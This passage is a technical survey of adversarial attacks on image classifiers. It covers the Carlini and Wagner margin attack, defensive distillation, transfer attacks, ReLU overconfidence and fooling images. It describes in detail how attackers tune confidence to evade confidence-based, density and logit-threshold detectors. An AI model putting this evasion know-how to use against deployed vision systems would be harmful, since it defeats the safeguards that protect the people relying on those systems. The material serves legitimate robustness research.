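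Images made with a minimum confidence lie beyond the boundary by design. In the linear example, the perturbation is 1.3 times the distance to the boundary, well short of the doubling that did harm. On photographs, it may still be too small to change what a person sees. Training on such images might therefore help or hurt, possibly depending on how high the attacker or defender sets the minimum.

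## Setting a margin: the Carlini and Wagner attack

Enhanced Targeted DeepFool checks the softmax score at every step and stops once the score is high enough. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an older attack that controls confidence through the logits instead. The attack's parameter kappa (κ) sets the logit margin that the target class should reach. Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test a defence that had seemed almost unbeatable, and published it at a security conference in 2017.

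### Trading distance against margin

The attacker knows the network's weights and wants the smallest change δ to a picture x that makes the network report the target class t, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. An optimiser cannot work directly with the condition that the network reports t, because the label changes in jumps. A small step usually leaves it unchanged and gives no hint of which direction is better. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a penalty f that falls as the target class gains on the others. In the L2 version of the attack, the program minimises

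‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes towards the target class, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The penalty is

f(x′) = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

The first quantity in the brackets is minus the logit margin m. The penalty is therefore −m while m is below κ, and stays at −κ once m exceeds κ.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST before choosing this form. Two of them measured the gap between the target class and the highest-scoring other class, one in logits and the other in softmax probabilities. With random targets, the logit version succeeded on every image and the softmax version on 44 per cent. For the hardest target class of each image, the softmax version's success rate fell to 18 per cent.

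The reason is that the softmax is nearly flat when one class is far ahead. For one of the softmax-based penalties, the average gradient was about 2^−20 at the original picture and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial one, about half a million times larger. A value of c large enough to start the search moving is therefore far too large later on, when the search moves quickly towards the target without keeping the distance small. The target's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly between the original picture and the altered one (correlation above 0.9), so a single value of c can work for the whole search.

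To keep the pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner optimise a new variable w, which can be any number, and compute each pixel value from it:

new pixel value = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the result always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. Clipping the pixel values after each step is simpler, but it can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The choice made little difference in practice. With the logit penalty and random targets, the average L2 distance on MNIST was 3.47 with the change of variable and 3.41 with clipping.

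The program finds c by a modified binary search. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the picture never reaches the target class. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the picture more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1. In 70 per cent of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5 per cent of the best one found.

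This search makes the attack slow. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps each. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, measured about 45 seconds per small image on a 32-layer ResNet, and about 65 seconds with κ = 10. An iterated version of the fast gradient sign method took a few thousandths of a second.

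Finally, the program rounds every pixel value to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. If rounding makes the attack fail, the program repairs the image by changing one value at a time. The attack therefore still works after the image is saved to a file, unlike the panda perturbation.

On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the attack reached a random target class for all 1,000 test images with an average L2 distance of 0.96. Changing about 22 per cent of an image's 268,203 values by one grey level would produce the same distance. When any wrong class counted as a success, the average was 0.32, about a third of DeepFool's 0.91. These results all use κ = 0, which sets no minimum confidence, so the 100 per cent success rate is not comparable with Enhanced Targeted DeepFool's.

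Carlini and Wagner also claim that their L-infinity version can give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes a value by one grey level. The average change they report was 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the least likely class, or about 1.5 and 2.6 grey levels, so their averages don't support the claim for every target.

### Why the margin settles at kappa

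A linear example shows what happens when the margin reaches κ. Suppose the original class leads the target by 10 logits, no third class matters, and each unit of L2 distance in the best direction raises the target's margin by 5. After a distance d, the margin is 5d − 10, and while it is below κ the program minimises

d² − c(5d − 10)

The minimum lies at d = 2.5c. Once the margin reaches κ, the penalty is constant, so its gradient is zero and only the distance term acts, pulling the picture back towards the original. If the margin then drops below κ, the penalty pushes it up again, so the picture settles where the margin equals κ.

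| Kappa | Distance at which the margin equals kappa | Smallest c that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 10 | 4.0 |

With κ = 5 and c = 1, the search would stop at a distance of 2.5 with a margin of only 2.5. The network would already output the target class, but with 92.4 per cent confidence instead of the 99.3 per cent that a margin of 5 gives. A program that enforces κ must therefore check the margin as well as the label before it accepts a value of c.

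The attack sets the margin more exactly than Enhanced Targeted DeepFool because it also pulls the image back towards the original picture. The last step of Enhanced Targeted DeepFool can raise the margin to about twice the required value. On a real network, the Carlini and Wagner search may still stop a little above κ or get stuck before reaching it.

### What kappa means as a confidence score

As with any margin, the confidence that a given κ produces depends on how many other classes have logits close to the strongest rival's. The table shows the case of one serious rival and the case in which all the other classes have equal logits, for ten classes and for a thousand:

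| Kappa | One rival | 9 equal rivals | 999 equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 100% (rounded) | 100% (rounded) | 100% (rounded) |

On a ten-class dataset such as MNIST, κ = 5 guarantees a confidence of at least about 94 per cent. On ImageNet it guarantees only 12.9 per cent, although the actual confidence will usually be much higher because the other classes' logits are not all equal. An attacker who needs a particular confidence on ImageNet may find it easier to check the softmax output directly.

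At κ = 40 with one rival, the confidence falls short of 1 by about 4 × 10^−18. Networks commonly compute with 32-bit numbers, so the score rounds to exactly 1 once the margin over a single rival exceeds about 17. Larger margins all give the same score, but the difference between them can still matter when the attacker tries the picture on a second network.

The effect of a given κ also depends on the network. Suppose a second network computes the same features as the one in the linear example, but its last layer multiplies every logit by 10. It still gives every picture the same label, but the original class now leads by 100, and each unit of distance adds 50 to the margin. With κ = 5, the attack stops at a distance of 2.1 instead of 3, although the confidence is again 99.3 per cent. The boundary is at a distance of 2 for both networks, so reaching the same confidence takes a tenth as much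 extra distance on the second one. The attacker would need κ = 50 to push the picture as far past the boundary as before.

Temperature scaling has the opposite effect. With T = 2, the attacker needs κ = 10 on the undivided logits to get the confidence that κ = 5 gave without scaling.

Ullah and Khojasteh measured the margins of a ResNet-50's ordinary answers. A wrong answer with κ = 5 would have a smaller margin than most of those answers, and one with κ = 40 would probably have a far larger margin than almost any of them.

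### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack mainly on defensive distillation, a method from Nicolas Papernot and colleagues for making a network harder to fool. The defender first trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, for example 100. The defender then uses this network's output probabilities as soft labels for the training images, so a handwritten 7 might be labelled "80 per cent seven, 20 per cent one". The defender trains a second network with the same architecture on these labels, again at temperature T, and then runs it at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues hoped that the soft labels would keep the second network from overfitting the training data.

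On MNIST, the reported success rate of the attack they used fell from 91 per cent at T = 1 to 24 per cent at T = 5 and 0.5 per cent at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner traced this apparent strength to the size of the logits. Because training divides the logits by 100, the network has to make them about 100 times larger to fit its labels. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, those large logits go into the softmax undivided. The mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. With margins that large, the winning class's confidence rounds to 1 and most other classes' probabilities round to 0. The gradient of the softmax output usually rounds to 0 too, so an attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in and misses the adversarial pictures that still exist nearby.

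Dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient repairs some of the older attacks. Carlini and Wagner had already reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that this correction, with two other small changes, let an existing attack reach the chosen class on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images while changing 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. The same division did not restore the fast gradient sign method, for reasons that remained unexplained.

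The new attack needs no such repair because its penalty uses the logits. It succeeded on every image against networks distilled at T = 100. These are the average distances for random targets, where L0 is the number of pixels changed:

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, L0 | 16 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
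| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 | 15 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is a little too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance the attack needed rose by about 80 per cent, to 0.60. But that is still only about 3 grey levels per value, so the defended network remains easy to fool. On MNIST, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance the attack needed.

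Distillation also makes the confidence score less useful. With logits this large, small margins are rare, so the network assigns nearly 100 per cent confidence to almost every answer, including its ordinary mistakes. Once an attacker has changed the answer, little extra perturbation is needed to reach high confidence, as when the last layer was multiplied by 10 in the linear example.

### Detectors and the confidence of attacked images

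When an attack stops at the decision boundary, the network has low confidence in the wrong answer, and a detector can use this to spot the attack. Pang and colleagues measured how well such detection works by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random normal picture gets a higher confidence score than a random attacked one (0.5 is no better than guessing). With κ = 0 on an ordinary 32-layer ResNet, the AUROC was 0.986 on MNIST and 0.995 on CIFAR-10, so a confidence threshold would have caught nearly all the attacks. With κ = 10, the AUROC was 0.000 on both datasets.

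An AUROC of zero, which is worse than chance, means that almost every attacked picture had a higher confidence than almost every normal one. A detector that rejected unusually high confidence would therefore have separated them nearly perfectly. An attacker who expects such a detector could choose a smaller κ to keep the margins close to those of normal pictures, so setting the margin with some accuracy is useful even to an attacker who could easily reach a larger one.

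High-confidence attacks also defeated defences that add noise to the picture or compress it before classification. These defences work only if the disturbance is strong enough to undo the perturbation but weak enough to leave the content recognisable. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that several of them restored a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to about 70 per cent against attacks designed to find the smallest possible change, compared with 76.13 per cent on unaltered pictures. Larger perturbations with higher confidence got past the defences, even when the attacker didn't know which one was in use.

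Other detectors use more than the softmax score. One of them, which Pang and colleagues call K-density, measures how close a picture's features in the network's last hidden layer are to those of training pictures with the same predicted class. The features of an attacked picture are often far from these. At κ = 10, where detection by confidence had failed completely, K-density had an AUROC of 0.911 on MNIST and 0.754 on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues raised these figures to 0.996 and 0.918 by training the network to spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes.

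These tests assume an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. Pang and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner, in a later study, evaded K-density and several other detectors by designing an attack for each. For K-density, the attacker adds a third term to the objective that penalises features far from those of the training images. With κ = 0, this attack fooled the detector on nearly every image when the network was trained in the ordinary way. With the new training, the attack failed on 77 per cent of MNIST images but only 12 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, though the average distortion on CIFAR-10 was about three times larger.

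Since κ was 0, however, those pictures had low confidence, and a confidence threshold would have caught them. Pang and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with κ = 5 and required each picture to pass both checks. None did, on either dataset or with either kind of training. This shows that high confidence does not defeat every detector, and it suggests that two different measures are harder to satisfy together than either is alone.

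This result is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Pang and colleagues counted a picture as evading the detector only if its density was above the median of the training pictures. A detector with that threshold would reject about half of all normal pictures, and a more practical threshold might have let some of the attacks through. The attack also had no limit on how much it could change a picture, so it was free to turn it into an ordinary picture of the target class, which would often have passed both checks. Pictures that pass therefore probably exist, and the search failed to find them. Distillation had looked strong for a similar reason.

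### Making an image on one network to fool another

A black-box attacker makes the picture on a substitute network (the source) and then uses it against a second network, whose boundary is slightly different. A picture that barely crosses the source's boundary may therefore still lie on the correct side of the second network's. A larger margin on the source makes this less likely.

Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with two networks of the same design, each trained on half of the training data. They raised κ from 0 to 40 in attacks on the first network. The share of pictures that also fooled the second rose roughly linearly up to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100 per cent. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100 per cent only at κ = 40. This gave them another way to break distillation, without using the defended network's gradients. The source network's confidence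 is effectively 1 at both κ = 20 and κ = 40, so it could not have predicted the difference in how well the pictures fooled the distilled network.

Pang and colleagues found that the pictures they made with κ = 0 to evade the K-density detector transferred poorly from a 32-layer ResNet to a 56-layer one. They fooled the second network less than half the time on MNIST and less than 15 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

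Targeted transfer was much harder between ImageNet networks than on MNIST. One team's account in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes ten-iteration targeted attacks, each built on a single model, that were tested on 1,000 images. The attacks generally worked on the network they were made for, but their success rate on other networks was close to zero, partly because the attacks stopped too early. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 finding that using many more iterations, with a loss that simply raises the target's logit, greatly increased targeted transfer.

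The most direct evidence on margins for ImageNet comes from Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*. They made pictures on one network with an L-infinity budget of 16 grey levels and counted how often another network reported the chosen class. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the margin on ResNet-50 rose quickly and then stalled at around 10. (They averaged the target's lead over the 20 strongest rivals, so this is not quite the logit margin that κ sets.) Dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 inside the attack's loss let the margin keep growing. After 300 iterations, these were the success rates with ResNet-50 as the source:

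| Loss used in the attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Target logit alone | 71.8% | 62.4% | 10.9% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 12.2% |

Attacks with larger margins transferred much better, even though the source network was already almost certain of the wrong class. The difference was even larger for unlikely target classes. When the target was the class ranked last for the original picture, plain cross-entropy succeeded on DenseNet-121 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for cross-entropy with temperature 5.

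The margin is probably only part of the cause. Weng and colleagues attribute the stall to the cross-entropy gradient, which shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. But their attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking every component equally would not change its steps. The temperature also changes the gradient's direction, which may account for some of the improvement. At a temperature of 1, the loss pushes mainly against the one or two strongest rival classes, while at a higher temperature it pushes against many. Raising the temperature further stopped helping, and the success rate on DenseNet-121 fell from 77.8 per cent at a temperature of 5 to 72.3 per cent at 100.

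The choice of source network mattered at least as much. With Inception-v3 as the source, none of the losses reached a 4 per cent success rate on any of the other three networks. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, pictures made on four networks at once produced the chosen label for 15 of 100 images with the temperature-5 loss and 16 with the plain logit loss. Training the receiving network against attacks blocked transfer almost completely. In a stronger version of the attack, pictures made on ResNet-50 reached the chosen class in 69.4 per cent of tries against an ordinary Inception-v3 and 0.7 per cent against an adversarially trained one.

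Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on other ways to improve transfer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) changes how the attack samples gradients around the picture. Its targeted success rate on the source network was 4 to 25 per cent higher than that of other sampling methods, and it transferred to most other networks better than the best competing method. Both gains are in success rates, which depend only on the predicted label, so they don't show that higher confidence caused the improvement.

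*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), which includes a study of targeted transfer from ResNet-50, bases its theory on a different margin: the target class's lead in probability under a hypothetical ideal classifier. In this theory, a picture transfers well when it resembles the target class by a standard that many networks share, and a large margin on one source network helps only if it reflects that resemblance. The paper assumes that its more target-related pictures have larger ideal margins, so the theorem by itself is not evidence that they do.

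Attacks also tend to transfer better when the source and target networks are both defended or both undefended. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks built on undefended ImageNet networks reduced the accuracy of other undefended networks by about 25 percentage points more, on average, than attacks built on defended ones. Against defended networks, attacks built on defended networks did better by 1.71 points.

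A higher margin on the source network therefore probably still helps when the source and target networks are similar and undefended. The best support for this is the 2023 experiment, but it changed the loss along with the margin. A cleaner test would keep the loss and the perturbation budget fixed and vary only κ on current networks. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to work on the target network, and even a very large margin would not change that.

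## How far ResNet50's score can be driven

The Carlini and Wagner attack stops increasing the logit margin once it reaches kappa. Without such a limit, an attack can keep raising the target's logit long after the confidence has reached 1. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, did this to a pretrained ResNet50. They made three altered versions of an arctic fox photograph that the network classified correctly with a confidence of 0.99. The network classified all three versions as a radio with a confidence of 1, but the radio logit was about 100 in the first, 500 in the second and 4,000 in the third.

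Ordinary photographs produce much lower logits than these. Across the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit for any class was about 52, and the highest for radio was about 23.

At each iteration, the attack computes the gradient of the radio logit with respect to the picture and moves the picture along it, without using the softmax or a loss. (The printed formula subtracts the gradient, which would lower the logit, so the minus sign is presumably a mistake.) Ozbulak and colleagues kept every pixel value between 0 and 255 but set no other limit on the change, and they ignored its visibility to save computing time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an attacker could reach a logit of 4,000 with an unnoticeable change. They claim that a penalty on distance would make the perturbation subtler without altering the results for logits and scores, but they report no test of this. The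 claim is unlikely to hold under a tight perturbation budget, which limits how far any logit can rise.

### Why the score stops at exactly one

In exact arithmetic, a softmax output is always less than 1, but on a computer it can reach 1 because of rounding. The software first subtracts the largest logit from all the logits to prevent overflow, since the usual 32-bit number format can't hold e^x when x is above about 88. The top class then contributes e^0 = 1 to the softmax denominator, the other classes together contribute a small number s, and the confidence is 1/(1 + s).

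It helps to write s as e^−M, where M is the top logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over the other classes, a definition from *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026). When one class accounts for almost all of that sum, M nearly equals the logit margin. When 999 other classes have equal logits, M is 6.9 less than the margin.

A short derivation by Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, gives the point at which s disappears. In a format with b significant bits, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^(1−b). If the computer adds less than half of that gap to 1, the result rounds back to 1. This happens when e^−M is below 2^−b, or

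M > b × ln 2

| Number format | Significant bits | M above which the score reads 1 | True shortfall from 1 at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (a 16-bit format) | 8 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | 6 × 10^−8 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | 1 × 10^−16 |

With a radio logit of 100 and 32-bit numbers, the score is exactly 1 as long as the other 999 logits are all below about 76. Raising the radio logit to 4,000 doesn't change the score, because rounding has already removed the other classes' contribution to the softmax sum.

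A score of exactly 1 also doesn't prove that an image was attacked. On the ResNet-50 that Ullah and Khojasteh measured, a tenth of the ordinary images had a wide enough margin over the runner-up class for the score to round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, assuming the other classes add little to the softmax. If the softmax were computed in bfloat16, more than half of the images would score exactly 1.

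The rounding also affects some attacks. Once M passes the threshold, standard software computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the top logit as zero, an error that *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls softmax collapse. An attack that follows this gradient would then stop pushing the target's logit up, although it would still push the other logits down until M reached about 88. Ozbulak and colleagues followed the gradient of the logit itself, so the rounding did not affect their attack.

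Barron and colleagues rewrote the functions to preserve the gradient. Their version also computes the logarithm of the probability accurately until M is about 88, which would let an operator distinguish a margin of 20 from one of 60. The ordinary score still can't show that difference, because the 32-bit format has no number between 1 − 2^−24 and 1. The operator has to look at the logits to tell a logit of 500 from one of 4,000.

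### Raising two classes together

The confidence score can also stay low while the logits rise. If two classes have logits far above all the others, their scores depend only on the gap between those two logits. A gap of 0.41 gives the higher class a score of 0.6, whether the logits are 20 and 19.59 or 400 and 399.59.

Ozbulak and colleagues used this in a second attack. At each iteration they moved the picture along the gradients of two chosen logits at once, with a larger step for the class with the lower logit. They started with a photograph of an apple, which ResNet50 classified with a confidence of 0.95, and produced versions in which the top logit rose while the confidence fell. With two classes the confidence can't drop below 0.5, but an attacker could lower it further by raising more classes together. Ten equally strong classes would each score about 0.1.

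They credit the idea to Carlini and Wagner, which seems to be a misreading, since that attack never deliberately raises a second class.

A picture with a confidence of 0.6 would fail a threshold of 0.9, so this attack is no use to someone who needs the system to accept the answer. But it can mislead people who judge an altered picture's danger by its confidence. They would class it as a weak attack that barely crossed the decision boundary, even though the two chosen classes score far above all the others.

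### The test on a second network

To measure strength without the softmax score, Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether pictures made on one network also fooled another. They took 2,500 ImageNet validation images that AlexNet, VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and ResNet50 all classified correctly. They ran both attacks on each network for 500 iterations, and after every iteration they recorded the top logit, its softmax score and whether the picture fooled the other two networks.

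For pictures made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet50, the single-class attack reached a score of 100 per cent on VGG-16 almost immediately. The share of pictures that transferred kept growing after that, as did the top logit. With the two-class attack, the score on VGG-16 stayed near 60 per cent while transfer increased just as steadily. The other pairs of networks showed the same overall pattern. Logits tracked transfer better than scores did, but still imperfectly, because they grew much less when the attack raised two classes.

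The graphs of these results all end at 100 per cent transfer, which overstates how well the attacks worked, because Ozbulak and colleagues removed every picture that had not transferred after 500 iterations. They removed between 200 and 500 pictures for each pair of networks, so the final rate was between 80 and 92 per cent. They also don't specify whether the second network had to predict the chosen class or whether any error counted. Distortion had no limit, so later iterations may have transferred partly because the picture was badly damaged. The test supports the claim that a source network's score is a poor measure of transfer, but its transfer rates are weak evidence about attacks limited to small distortions.

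### A detector that reads logits

If over-optimised pictures have logits that no genuine photograph reaches, a detector can look for them. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, built one from a standard rule for outliers. For each class, they collected the top logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. They found the value below which a quarter of these logits lie (Q1) and the value below which three quarters lie (Q3), and set the threshold at

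Q3 + k × (Q3 − Q1)

Suppose Q1 is 14 and Q3 is 20 for some class. With k = 3, the detector rejects any picture assigned to that class with a logit above 38. Computing the thresholds takes a single pass over the training data, and checking a picture afterwards costs almost nothing. These are the shares of genuine images that the detector wrongly flagged:

| Network | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Smallest k with no false alarms |
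|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.009% | 0% | 3.9 |
| VGG-16 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.004% | 4.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.001% | 4.9 |

At k = 3 on ResNet50, about one genuine image in 11,000 sets off a false alarm. Ozbulak and colleagues chose the values in the last column so that no image in their data would exceed the threshold. The zero rate there is therefore guaranteed for their data but may not hold for new photographs.

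It is much less clear how many attacks the detector catches. For ResNet50 the researchers report 79 per cent, which one table heading describes as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. They calculated it by making 500 attacked pictures for each of ten ImageNet classes and noting the highest logit that any picture in the class reached. The figure is the share of the range from zero to that logit that lies above the detector's threshold, averaged over the classes. If the threshold is 40 and the most extreme picture reaches 200, the result is 80 per cent, even if all the other pictures stop at 30 and go undetected. The measure also rises as the attack becomes more extreme, which may explain the finding that the method works better on larger images, where the attacks reached much higher logits.

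Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stops at a modest margin gets past this detector. An attacker who has the weights only has to cap the logit, which hardly interferes with high confidence. If the attack pushed every other logit below 8, a radio logit of 20 would be enough for 99 per cent, and at least one genuine photograph has a logit above 20. Enhanced Targeted DeepFool stops at about this kind of margin without a cap. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest using the threshold as a first check that takes little computation, before stronger defences. That seems reasonable, since it would catch the 4,000-logit radio and also a two-class picture with extreme logits, which a limit on the softmax score would miss.

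### Why a high score needs no evidence

Networks like ResNet50 can produce extreme logits partly because of how they respond to inputs far from their training data. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers inside the network with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough number will bring the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

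The proof starts by dividing the space of possible inputs into regions according to which units inside the network are switched on. Within one region the network is linear, so the logit of class k for an input x is v(k) · x + a(k), where v(k) and a(k) are constants for that region. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves a region cannot come back to it. Now multiply x by a growing factor α. The input moves outwards along a straight line, crosses some regions and eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on,

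logit of class k = α × (v(k) · x) + a(k)

The class with the largest v(k) · x therefore pulls ahead of every other class at a constant rate, and its confidence tends to 1. If its lead over the only serious competitor is 0.5α − 3, the two classes are level at α = 6. The confidence is 99.9 per cent at α = 20, and at α = 40 the lead is 17 and the confidence rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The confidence rises because the input moves further in the same direction, not because the picture looks more like that class.

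The theorem requires a network made of piecewise linear parts. ResNet50 qualifies because convolutions, residual connections, ReLU and average or max pooling are all piecewise linear. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical v(k) in the outer region, because neither score would then outgrow the other. Hein and colleagues consider such a tie hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The result holds for "almost any input" because the only exceptions are inputs for which the leading classes tie exactly, and a random input has zero probability of being one of these. The theorem does not let an attacker choose the class, since the direction of x determines which class wins.

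Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because a margin that grows without limit still grows without limit when divided by a constant. Abstaining below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1.

The theorem's most important limit for images is the valid pixel range. It needs inputs of unlimited size, and pixel values stop at 1, so it guarantees nothing about real image files. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They took images of random noise and looked for the smallest factor that gave 99.9 per cent confidence, which usually produced invalid images. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid range and counted how many still had a confidence above 95 per cent:

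| | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Share above 95% in the valid range | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Multiplying the noise values by 8.1 and then cutting them off at 1 would turn about 88 per cent of them into exactly 1. The networks were thus highly confident about almost blank pictures. Average confidence on unscaled noise was between 0.46 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. When Hein and colleagues let an attack change each noise value by up to 0.3, the average reached 1.000 on all four datasets. They tested only small networks on small images, and not on ImageNet. Training networks to be less confident on inputs away from the training data makes high scores harder to reach, but they conclude that only a different architecture could remove the problem on unbounded inputs.

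Many newer networks do not meet the theorem's conditions because they replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the theorem does not automatically extend to these networks, although the output of the GELU network it measured also grew without limit in both directions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard size, may matter more. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that a single such layer keeps a network's output stable far from the data. A network can still be highly confident when its logits are limited.

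### Pictures of nothing

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already reported high AlexNet scores on meaningless pictures within the valid pixel range. An evolutionary program changed pictures at random and kept, for each of the thousand ImageNet classes, the one with the highest confidence so far. One version changed pixel values individually and produced images resembling television static. Another evolved small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, which produced regular patterns. The median confidence over the classes was 88.11 per cent for the patterns and 21.59 per cent for the static, although 45 classes had static images with at least 99 per cent confidence.

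People could not recognise the patterned pictures, but the patterns often contained something typical of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns what distinguishes one class from the others, which takes far less than a whole object. To score highly, a picture therefore needs some evidence that favours the target over the other 999 classes, even if nothing in it shows that the object is there.

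Requiring several networks to agree gave limited protection. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three networks, evolutionary search still found pictures for 231 classes on which the averaged confidence was at least 90 per cent.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these experiments on newer networks and added a simpler attack. SPOOF starts with a black picture. It picks one pixel, one colour channel and a new value at random, and keeps the change if the target's confidence rises. It repeats this 50,000 times for each class. The attacker needs no gradients, only the network's scores. These are the results for the thousand ImageNet classes:

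| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled | Median share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

On ResNet50, pictures that are almost 99 per cent black receive a median score of 98 per cent for a class they do not show. The mean is only 79.53 per cent, which implies that the harder half of the classes averaged about 60 per cent, so many of those pictures would fail a strict threshold. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, had no such low-scoring half. It uses both GELU and layer normalisation, so whatever protection these give far from the data, they did not help it against mostly black pictures.

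The repeated experiments also show that the figure for static was low in 2014 mostly because the search stopped too soon. Gupta and colleagues got a median of 25.89 per cent on AlexNet with roughly the original effort, and 99.91 per cent with about six times as many queries per class. The same increase raised the median on ResNet50 from 28.67 to 79.51 per cent.

Whether retraining helps depends on how much of the network the defender retrains. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class containing 9,000 of their patterned images and trained a new ImageNet network. When they evolved new patterns against it, the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of the same process had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

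Gupta and colleagues also added a class of fooling pictures, with 10,000 training examples, but retrained only the last layer of each network. SPOOF then reached a median score of 99.72 per cent on ResNet50 with 1.74 per cent of the pixels changed, and 99.99 per cent on the transformer with 2.95 per cent changed. They allowed SPOOF 150,000 queries per class this time, three times as many as before, so the higher scores do not mean that retraining made the networks easier to fool.

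Attacks that kept the same number of queries give a fairer comparison, and their results were mixed. After ResNet50 was retrained, the median for evolved static fell from 79.51 to 2.60 per cent, but the median for evolved patterns rose from 51.62 to 60.05 per cent. On the transformer, retraining did not stop the static (99.49 per cent before, 99.95 after). Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience. That is too broad, because they retrained only the last layer, which can only reweigh features that the rest of the network computes as before. Nguyen and colleagues' result suggests that training the whole network might do better on ImageNet, but they tested it against patterns on AlexNet, not against sparse pictures like SPOOF's.

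## Raising confidence in errors the model already makes

With its older PyTorch weights, ResNet50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet's validation images even without an attack. An attacker who wants a system to act on wrong answers can therefore leave every predicted label unchanged and alter only the confidence scores, raising them for wrong answers and lowering them for correct ones. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) presented such an attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*.

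### Answering only above a threshold

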